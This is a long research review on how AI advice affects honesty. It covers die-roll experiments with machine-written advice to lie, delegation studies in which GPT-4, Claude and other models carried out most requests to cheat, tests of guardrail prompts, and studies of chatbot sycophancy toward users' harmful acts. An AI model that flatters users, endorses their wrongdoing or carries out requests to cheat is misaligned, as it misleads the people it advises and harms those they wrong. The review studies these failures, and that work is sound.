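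*Permission from the researchers.* The experiment introduced the advice with the words "To help you with your decision", so participants who then read a recommendation to lie might have inferred that the researchers didn't mind, whoever had written it. The baseline group got no such signal. The groups advised to be honest provide some evidence against this explanation, because their advice was introduced in the same way and they didn't become more honest. But people may be more willing to accept permission to take money than a request not to. An employee using a company's own chatbot could likewise infer that the company didn't mind, so this effect could also contribute to dishonesty outside the experiment.

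The advice was one short text that advisees hadn't asked for. They couldn't ask questions or object, and they had no history with the adviser. In a conversation, a chatbot could answer a person's particular doubts about lying. In the 2021 paper, Leib and colleagues suggest that personalised advice might be more effective and that their result is therefore probably a lower bound. But it may not be, because the researchers showed people the advice just before the decision, while in ordinary life many people would skim it, forget it or never ask for it.

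*Screened advice.* The advisees read only texts that two coders had found clear and coherent. Leib and colleagues propose testing unscreened texts to see how small the effect can get, and training an AI on feedback about which advice works to see how large it can get. Hackenburg and colleagues later tried something similar to the second idea in political persuasion, and found that choosing the most promising of many possible replies made a small model considerably more persuasive.

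GPT-J is far weaker than current chatbots and writes noticeably worse. A current model could give better reasons for lying, but developers also train current models to refuse some harmful requests. Leib and colleagues distinguish between whether an AI system gives corrupting advice and whether a person follows it. They studied only the second question, using a model they had deliberately trained to recommend lying. As an informal check on the first, they asked the companion chatbot Replika whether it preferred money or honesty, and it answered "money". This one answer from an early chatbot doesn't show how often today's systems recommend cheating.

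### Replications and newer chatbots

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data from the main experiment. They reproduced all its main findings, which also held when they varied the statistical methods. This makes errors in the analysis less likely, but doesn't test whether the effect would appear again with different people. In their summary, they also repeat the imprecise claim that dishonest behaviour rose by about 15 per cent.

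No one seems to have published a repeat of the die-roll experiment with new participants and a current chatbot. This is surprising, because the experiment is cheap and takes each participant about eight minutes. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports die-roll experiments with AI systems, but the participants told a machine how to report ten rolls for them and received no advice.

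Researchers have tested newer chatbots as advisers on other paid decisions, with mixed results. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced people, but significantly less.

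The people who over-reported a die roll earned extra money, whereas those who chose the worse fund made a mistake. So AI advice can change choices with money at stake even when following it is bad for the person advised, at least if they don't notice. The result also suggests that human and AI advisers, who performed equally well in the die-roll experiment, may not do so in live conversations. Leib and colleagues had an AI imitate human texts and then screened both to the same standard, which Greubel and colleagues didn't do.

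By contrast, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that donations did not differ between participants who discussed how much to give with a chatbot, those who discussed it with another person and those who got no advice. The chatbot shared more facts than the human advisers, and more often gave an opinion and justified its recommendations. Participants also found it more convincing and trustworthy.

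The null result on donations doesn't contradict the die-roll results. Donating costs money, whereas following advice to lie earns it, and people may be more willing to accept advice that earns them money. An adviser could also change individual decisions without changing the average, by encouraging some people to give more and others to give less. In each main die-roll group, by contrast, all the texts encouraged the same behavior. Similarly, the AI in the charity experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argued for donating, and it raised the amount people gave. The null result is still a good reason not to assume that a chatbot changes what people do whenever they find it convincing.

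Some members of the original team have also studied a choice with a more visible loser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) offered 60 people a choice between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a human recommending one of the options. The researchers wanted real decisions for other people to judge. They didn't set out to measure how the advice affected the choices, and 60 people in five groups were far too few to do so.

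A second group of 633 people in the United States decided how severely to punish these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point they spent took three from the person who had chosen. Punishers spent an average of 5.4 points on someone who had kept everything without advice, 4.3 if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to the punishment.

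Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. This may partly be because each judge saw every combination of advice and behaviour, which made the differences between the combinations hard to overlook. The judges also punished generous people slightly more when they ignored advice, so some of the leniency may be a reward for following advice. But following advice reduced punishment over three times as much for selfish choices as for generous ones, which suggests the judges also treated the advice as a partial excuse.

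## Why people follow advice to break a rule

Advice to lie about a die roll more than doubled the amount of lying, while advice to be honest changed almost nothing. There are at least four possible explanations. The advice may give people an excuse. It may change what they believe about how others behave and what others approve of. It may let them share the blame with the adviser, or it may just remind them that they could lie. The explanations make different predictions:

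| Explanation | After advice to lie, people should | Advice to be honest should |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | find lying easier to justify | do little |
| Norms | think lying more common or more accepted | reduce lying |
| Shared blame | hold the adviser partly responsible | do little |
| Reminder | lie more, without changing their opinion of lying | increase lying too, if it mentions cheating |

### Excuses and the failure of honest advice

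According to Köbis and colleagues, research on people who face temptation alone shows that they generally break ethical rules only as far as they can justify it. Suppose someone rolls a two. They would like the extra £2 for reporting a six, but they also want to keep seeing themselves as honest. If an adviser assures them that over-reporting is harmless, they can take the money and keep that self-image.

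Advice to be honest is no use to someone who wants an excuse to lie. They needed no excuse if they were going to tell the truth, and if they were going to lie, they probably already had one, such as that the researchers can afford it, which they can keep by ignoring the advice. This would explain why only the advice to lie had an effect. But advice to be honest also had less room to change the reports, and many of the texts were poor, so its failure is only weak evidence that people were looking for excuses.

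The simplest norm explanation fits this result less well. If people use advice to judge how others behave, a text urging honesty should make them more honest. The explanation also makes no firm prediction about AI advisers. Leib and colleagues point out that human advice might be the better guide to social norms, because norms come from people. But an AI system learns from text by many people, so its advice might represent common opinion better than one person's.

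The explanation that advice reminds people they can cheat looks the weakest. Many of the texts promoting honesty also mentioned cheating, and one mentioned that nobody would see a cheater's number, but people who read AI advice promoting honesty lied no more than people who read nothing. The appeal to honesty might have cancelled out the reminder, but participants had little need of a reminder, since they had answered comprehension questions about the task and some of those who read no advice also lied.

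### Moral wiggle room

The best-known evidence that people look for excuses comes from an experiment that involved no advice. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how much money they and a stranger receive. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. As Spiekermann (2013) recounts in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 74 per cent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

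Other dictators did not know what the stranger would get. A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1. In that case, A was better for both of them. The dictator could click a button to find out which version applied, at no cost.

Forty-four per cent of dictators didn't click, and 86 per cent of those chose A. Of those who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25 per cent chose it. By these figures, more than half of dictators took A when it was the selfish option, compared with 26 per cent when everyone knew the payments from the start.

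People who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked to see the information, since it was free and helped them get the result they wanted. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people choose fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Not knowing gave them "moral wiggle room", meaning they could take the money without having clearly decided to harm anyone.

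Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the original paper, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 56 treatment effects covering 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically, a smaller drop than in the original experiment.

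People who avoid the information aren't necessarily fooling themselves. Spiekermann suggests that some sincerely believe they must be generous only when they know that the other person will lose out. Someone with this view could choose not to press the button and still think they had acted fairly, because they would be following a rule, though a lenient one that suits them.

A person who reports a false die roll can't be uncertain in the same way, because they have just seen the die. But advice could still give them room to doubt whether lying is wrong in this case. Spiekermann separates facts about an action, such as how much the stranger gets, from facts about which norm applies, and argues that people form convenient beliefs about both. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, one person proposed how to share $10 and could leave it to a coin toss between an equal split and $8 for themselves.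 The toss favoured the proposer on average, yet 81 per cent of proposers considered it fair, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers also believed that 76 per cent of receivers would agree with them.

This result makes the norm explanation and the excuse explanation harder to tell apart. If people readily believe in norms that suit them, they may accept an adviser's claim that everybody over-reports and ignore a claim that most people are honest. Beliefs about norms would then cause the lying, but only advice to lie would change what people do, as the excuse explanation predicts.

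### What people said after the die roll

After the die roll, Leib and colleagues collected ratings from 0 to 100 that test some of these predictions. Their main comparison covers people who knew whether a human or an AI had written their advice. The no-advice ratings come from the baseline group.

| Over-reporting is | No advice | Advice to be honest | Advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable | 29.4 | 28.5 | 41.0 |
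| Common | 66.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| Appropriate | 24.7 | 26.0 | 33.9 |

People who received advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable, which the excuse explanation predicts, and as more common and more appropriate, which the norm explanation predicts. These effects did not detectably differ between human-written and AI-written advice. The reminder explanation does not predict these changes without some further step.

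The honest advice left all three ratings close to the baseline group's. This partly supports the norm explanation, because advice that doesn't change people's beliefs about norms shouldn't change what they do either. Perhaps the texts were too weak to convince anyone that most people are honest. A text that gave the true figures from earlier experiments, in which many people reported honestly, would be a better test.

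The answers about blame gave less support to the idea that people share it with the adviser. Participants attributed most of the responsibility for their report to themselves, whether an AI or a human had advised them. On a scale from 0 (entirely their own responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), the average was 28 for people who knew that an AI had advised them and 27 for people who knew that a human had. In the groups that didn't know the source, people who read AI advice to lie did not assign the adviser a reliably larger share than people who read AI advice to be honest (26 and 24).

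Even so, the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 37 points, so some people must have held the adviser mainly responsible. The question was also about responsibility for the report, not blame for a lie. People who reported truthfully had no blame to share but may still have credited the adviser with part of the decision. The combined answers could therefore hide a shift of blame among the people who lied.

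Participants also rated their guilt, which an excuse ought to reduce. Average guilt was about a third higher after advice to lie than without advice (a difference that could be due to chance), while the amount of lying more than doubled. People may therefore have felt less guilty about each lie, but the ratings don't seem to mainly reflect lying. People advised to be honest felt only about half as guilty as those given no advice, although they lied about as much. Advice to be honest may have reassured people who gave up money by telling the truth.

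### Why these answers can't establish the cause

Participants gave these answers after reporting their roll, so the higher justifiability ratings could reflect a belief that led people to lie or an excuse they made up afterwards. People who have lied may also assume that others do the same, which would raise their estimate of how common lying is.

Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow that shows how a choice can shape later opinions about fairness. People worked in pairs, and both prepared the same number of letters for posting, but the researcher arbitrarily credited one of them with more money per letter. That person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 per cent on average. Afterwards they divided money between two strangers in the same position as the original pair, with nothing to gain for themselves, and still favoured the one with the higher rate. People who had not first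 made a choice for themselves divided the strangers' money equally. Some people seem to have adopted a rule because it benefited them and then applied it to others, although they may also have sympathised with the stranger who, like them, had the higher rate.

Adjusting for the survey ratings can't show whether people's beliefs led them to lie. When Leib and colleagues added the ratings to their analysis, the gap in average reports between the group that read undisclosed AI advice to lie and the group that read undisclosed AI advice to be honest shrank by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40 points. The gap could have shrunk because beliefs influenced the reports, or because people formed the beliefs afterwards to excuse what they had done. People who rated lying as more justifiable and more common tended to give higher reports, while ratings of how appropriate lying is and how responsible the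 adviser was had no clear relation to the reports.

Advice to lie raised the average justifiability rating by about 12 points. A rough calculation suggests that people making excuses after lying explains only part of this rise. If the advice caused one person in four to lie, and only those people changed their ratings, their ratings would have had to rise by an average of 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 points, nearly half the scale. It is more plausible that the advice also changed the opinions of some people who didn't lie, or who would have lied anyway. Even so, a change of opinion may not be what caused the other people to lie.

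Another problem is that the die rolls were private, so the researchers couldn't identify the honest people who had read the advice and check whether they too came to think lying more acceptable. A better test would be to ask people how acceptable they find lying after they read the advice, without having them roll a die. Researchers could also vary the advice. Some people could read that most participants over-report, others that over-reporting harms nobody, and others that the adviser will take responsibility. If only one of these claims increased lying, it would be much clearer which explanation is right.

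### Whether other people accept the excuse

Someone who rolls a die alone only has to justify their actions to themselves, but outside the laboratory, people who act on bad advice may also have to explain themselves to others. In the experiment on punishing selfish choices, strangers were more lenient towards people who had followed selfish advice and kept all the money, and harsher towards those who had ignored generous advice. This was true whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

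Leib and colleagues had predicted this from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain one another's behaviour. When someone acts selfishly after another person urged them to, observers can partly attribute the selfishness to outside influence, but they are more likely to see it as the person's own if the advice was to be generous. The punishers never read the advice and knew only which option it recommended, so its arguments can't have persuaded them.

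Taking selfish advice first, as an excuse, would have saved selfish people only about 13 pence. At the experiment's exchange rate, the average punishment for keeping everything was about 65 pence without advice, 52 pence after selfish advice and 73 pence after generous advice. Keeping everything paid £1.60 more than sharing, so selfish people would have come out well ahead in all three cases.

The punishers also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser, again on a scale from 0 (all the person's) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average was 15.9 when the person had ignored a human's advice to be generous. When the person had followed selfish advice, it was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. So the punishers assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI than to a human, but they didn't punish people more for following the AI's advice. Leib and colleagues suggest that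 a two-point difference may be too small to make anyone spend money on extra punishment. The scale also forced the punishers to take responsibility away from one party to give it to the other.

Outside such a scale, people can blame the adviser without excusing the person who acted. In a study of human and robot moral advisers, Hanson, Starr and colleagues found that people blamed advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves.

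Research on human advisers suggests that advice can excuse a selfish act. In *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, advice to act selfishly substantially reduced punishment, even though everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell decision makers what they wanted to hear. The advice seemed to work partly by making the selfish act look more necessary, but it also made the act seem less wrong. There was some evidence that selfish people became more selfish when advisers were available. If the same holds for AI, a manager could reduce the blame for an unpopular decision by first asking a chatbot that is likely to agree.

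### Delegation and moral distance

People can have an AI system lie for them instead of asking it whether to lie. Köbis and colleagues argued in 2021 that such delegation was the greater danger. They judged that AI advisers could corrupt people about as much as human advisers do, but that AI delegates might be worse than human ones.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this idea. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent of them reported all ten truthfully. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

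Some people wrote rules for which number the program should report for each possible roll, and about 75 per cent of them chose honest rules. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, and about half picked the honest set. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only 12 to 16 per cent chose full accuracy, a range that covers this study and a second one in which people could choose whether to delegate. About half of the people in the second study delegated, and they were about as dishonest as the people who had no choice.

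The researchers explain the pattern by how openly people had to ask for a lie. Someone writing rules must state that a two should become a six, while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave that to the machine without admitting, even to themselves, that they have asked it to cheat. This is an example of moral distance, the separation people feel between themselves and a wrong that someone or something else carries out.

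The 12 to 16 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect, however. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people would have chosen it at random. Some who chose a position near the middle may have seen it as a sensible compromise, not a request to lie. But people did not choose at random. Between a third and a half of the dishonest group asked for the maximum profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. The results also held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

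The fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules is harder to explain by vagueness, and the researchers hadn't expected it. Perhaps it is easier to write a rule for a roll that hasn't happened than to look at a two and type a six. People also write the rules only once, whereas someone who reports each roll has to lie every time.

It is also unclear how much of the moral distance comes from using a machine. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that "using AI creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". But when 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot, they did not ask the chatbot for detectably more cheating in the die-roll task. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, people wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human 85.0 per cent, a small but reliable difference. How people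 gave instructions seems to have mattered much more than whether a machine received them.

### Why taking advice is a different act

Someone who takes advice to lie has little distance from the lie, because they type the false number themselves. They may have an excuse, but they can't easily avoid knowing that they lied.

The sizes of the delegation and advice effects can't be compared directly. Participants in the delegation experiments saw their rolls on a screen and may have suspected that the researchers could see them too, and people tend to be more honest in that version of the task. The advice experiment used a private die and a single roll. The delegation results support the idea that people lie more when they can still feel honest, but they don't show that advice works this way.

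An AI assistant could both give the advice and act on it. For example, it might suggest inflating an expense claim and then file the claim when the user agrees. The user would have an excuse for the lie and some distance from it, but none of these experiments tested this.

### When the delegate refuses

When someone delegates a task, the delegate also decides whether to cheat, and can refuse. In the study, 975 people carried out instructions written by others and were paid for doing what the writer wanted, so those who refused gave up money. The Max Planck summary reports that the participants complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model, complied with 93 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. An AI system may therefore increase cheating even if people ask it to cheat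 no more often than they ask each other.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues then tested whether short messages, which they call guardrails, would make AI systems refuse. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was a ban on misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the AI system) or at the end of the user's request.

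Without a guardrail message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent. GPT-4 mostly refused after any of these messages. The three newer models usually went on cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, the models cheated less to begin with, and all the messages placed after the request worked fairly well, except on Llama.

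The most effective guardrail, a sentence forbidding the specific kind of cheating, is hard to use in practice. A person who wants to cheat won't add it, so the operator would have to foresee each kind of cheating and attach the sentence automatically. The researchers regard this as a poor basis for safety. Much newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The tests also measured whether a model would carry out a lie itself, and a model that refuses to misreport a number might still advise someone else to do it.

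## When the AI approves of what the user has done

The advice to lie about die rolls came from a model that researchers had trained to give it, but a chatbot can also encourage wrongdoing when nobody intends it to. Suppose someone leaves their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park has no bins, then asks a chatbot whether that was all right. If the chatbot says it was, they may see no need to apologise and may do it again.

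This unearned approval is a form of sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user more than the case deserves. Weight on advice can't measure the effect of agreement, so researchers ask people how sure they are that they were right and what they intend to do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*. First they measured how often AI systems approve of what users describe.

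### How often models approve

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three sets of messages and calculated each model's action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = replies that openly approve ÷ (replies that openly approve + replies that openly disapprove)

The approval rate excludes replies that take no clear position, because human raters often disagreed about whether such replies implied approval. The raters agreed on open approval and disapproval about 84 per cent of the time, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. If 60 replies approve, 40 disapprove and 100 take no clear position, the approval rate is 60 per cent.

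| Messages | Number | Models' average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48% more often than humans |
| Posts about quarrels in which Reddit users judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% |

The statements about harmful acts came from an advice forum on Reddit. One person considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university, and another considered claiming that the postal service had returned documents they had never sent.

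The summary of the *Science* article says that AI approved "49% more often than humans", and the main text gives 48 per cent for the advice requests. These figures seem to be percentage points rather than relative increases, because the article's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39 per cent. That would mean the models approved in about 87 per cent of their clear replies, whereas a relative increase of 48 per cent would put the rate at only about 58 per cent.

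For the posts about quarrels, the researchers limited the models to a one-word verdict. A model choosing at random would have sided with the writer half the time, so an average of 51 per cent could reflect poor judgement as well as a tendency to please. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56 per cent.

The 47 per cent approval rate for harmful acts counts only replies that took a clear position. The typical model did so for 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly approved of roughly one in ten. The remaining replies weren't necessarily harmless, since some helped the user without commenting on the act. Many statements were single sentences taken out of context. For example, one writer regretted having set up surveillance in a room, and a model could reply kindly to that person without approving of spying.

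A better test of whether a model simply sides with the user is to describe the same quarrel to it twice, once from each side, and count how often it finds the narrator not at fault both times. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models did this in 62.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random verdicts. Some of these verdicts could be mistakes caused by incomplete accounts, because people who tell their own side may leave out whatever counts against them.

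### Reddit users as a yardstick

Researchers need some idea of how often AI should approve before they can say it approves too often. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with newspaper-style advice columnists and with the most popular comments on Reddit. For the posts about quarrels, they took the top comment as the community's verdict. They chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster, which is the only reason the human approval rate for those posts is zero.

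Popular comments can be harsh. When someone confessed to growing close to a young colleague with a pregnant girlfriend, the human answer included "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude, Anthropic's model, called the decision to keep a distance difficult but honourable. Claude's reply may have been too kind, but the human reply wasn't especially good advice either.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison with humans. Meng writes that popular comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in a blog post, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026). A friend who hears about a quarrel will probably be gentler than a stranger online.

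In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the quarrel because many users expect AI to be neutral. Their results also held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead of from Reddit. They say it is an open question whether the gap would be larger or smaller if they compared AI with the user's friends.

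The comparison with online workers makes it less likely that Reddit's bluntness created the whole gap, but those workers are strangers too. If friends approve as often as chatbots do, talking to AI may be no worse than talking to friends, though it would still be a poor substitute for an impartial opinion. The objection matters less for the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply directly.

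### Three experiments on approval

In the first two experiments, people in the United States imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit posts, such as one about household chores. Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel.

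In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these last three ratings to measure willingness to make amends. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

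| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The differences in points are more informative than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. The one-point difference in the last experiment is a rise of 25 per cent, but it would be about 33 per cent if the scale ran from 0 to 6.

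The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels. They had probably already thought about what happened, whereas someone who has just read about an imaginary quarrel has little information besides the AI's reply. Live conversations about real quarrels are closer to how people use chatbots, so the half-point reduction seen there is the better estimate of how much approval reduces the wish to make amends.

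Neither a warm, chatty style nor the belief that a human wrote the reply made a detectable difference to either measure. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to solve the problem, since approval has much the same effect in a formal reply as in a friendly one.

In the second experiment, approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. A reputation for neutrality may make flattery more powerful, but participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them. In the live conversations, about 7 per cent of people who had talked to the approving model described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, roughly the same share as with the disapproving model.

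Fewer than 10 per cent of the approving model's messages suggested considering how the other person might see things, while the disapproving model's messages did this far more often. This could explain the results, because people who don't think about the person they upset have less reason to apologise. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but they could do so with a model that approves of the user and still asks how the other person felt.

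### Approval compared with no advice

The live experiment had no group without AI, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from approval. The percentages imply that people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being right after approval and about 4.2 after disapproval. A rating of 5.0 without any conversation would mean that approval barely affected them and most of the gap came from the chatbot calling their conduct unacceptable, while a rating of 4.2 would mean that approval caused the whole gap.

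Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but they could still have asked some participants to think about their quarrel on their own.

It is also unclear which version of the chatbot led people to better judgements. The researchers chose ambiguous quarrels for the live experiment, such as one in which someone upset their partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, so a chatbot that made them want to apologise would not have improved their judgement.

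Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, make the missing comparison between deciding with and without a chatbot, though for different decisions. They gave about 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing a sum with a stranger, investing, and contributing to a shared pot, and most involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

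Conversations with the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it was sycophantic, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would push people further apart. Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversations reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The effect was no different in moral tasks. Only one task, about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of people moving apart.

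The researchers then told the chatbot to help users feel confident about their leaning. Supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent of the total, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chatbot. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the benefit of the advice, but it did not make choices more extreme than they would have been with no chatbot.

These results conflict less than they seem to, since both studies found that people stay closer to their original view when a chatbot supports it more. Conlon and Schwardmann add that even flattering advice can contain useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

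That benefit may be smaller in a quarrel. Someone deciding how to invest can learn a fact from the chatbot, but when someone asks about an argument with their sister, the chatbot has only the user's account of it. People also have more reason to defend something they have already done than a choice they haven't made. The money tasks therefore don't show that approval is harmless in personal disputes. Repeating the live experiment with a no-AI group would settle much of this question.

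### Intentions and apologies

Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they should do, but did not check whether anyone apologised. In the petition experiments, how much a message changed people's opinions had little relation to how much it led them to act. Someone may agree that they should apologise and never do it, or say they won't and then apologise when they next see the other person.

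The messages that participants wrote are a little closer to behaviour. After disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after approval. But the quarrels in this part were imaginary, and nobody received the messages. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so they may have repeated the verdict they had just read.

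Repeated approval could have effects that a single conversation doesn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. The difference was small, but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It seems to have had more to do with feeling understood than with feeling certain. People who ask a chatbot for advice instead of a friend or relative also lose the chance that the friend or relative will disagree with them.

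### Why developers may keep the flattery

In the live experiment, people rated the approving model's answers about 9 per cent higher for quality than the disapproving model's. They also trusted the approving model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The first experiment gave similar results.

This preference can lead developers to produce flattering models even if they never set out to. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, so if users give higher ratings to replies that take their side, training makes such replies more common. A developer who notices the problem may hesitate to fix it because users might leave for a more agreeable competitor. Some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, who don't rate the replies, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

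Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

The evidence on preferences has the same weakness as the evidence on judgement, because people can like approval more than condemnation without wanting ever more approval. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people about conversations with the ordinary chatbot and with the more flattering one, people found the more flattering one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. People may like moderate support and grow suspicious of more, at least when they are deciding about money.

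Conlon and Schwardmann also gave the opening messages from their 30 tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the main consumer chatbots in September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024. The researchers find this reassuring, because it suggests that competition isn't making models steadily worse. But the trend would also be flat if companies had already settled on the amount of flattery that users like, in which case competition would not reduce it either.

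Developers could reduce this approval through training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had models list the people whom a user's actions might affect and judge whether each would find a reply acceptable. They then trained the models to prefer replies judged acceptable to all of them. This training reduced approval of harmful acts from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent, and approval of writers whom Reddit users had blamed from 75.0 to 34.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of quarrels in which the models cleared both sides from 62.9 to 26.6 per cent.

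The method needs no human ratings, so it avoids rewarding answers just because users like them. But the researchers trained and tested mainly small models, and did so separately for each kind of message. They also measured success largely by whether the models matched Reddit's verdicts or withheld approval, so they did not show that users would get better advice.

### Models of late 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, between March and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three. The experiments on how people respond to approval remain useful, but the approval rates are a much weaker guide to what a chatbot would answer today.

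Most tests also reach models through an API, the interface for software developers, while the public uses an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They gave four models the same posts about quarrels and checked for four kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and telling each side of the same dispute that it was not at fault. The table combines all four kinds.

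| Model | Public app or website | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

For three of the four AI systems, the version most people use was more sycophantic than the one researchers usually test. Companies may give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though Klem and Peters could not see any. DeepSeek was the exception because of one measure, how often it cleared both sides in a dispute. It did so in 82.3 per cent of disputes through developer access and 43.0 per cent on its public site.

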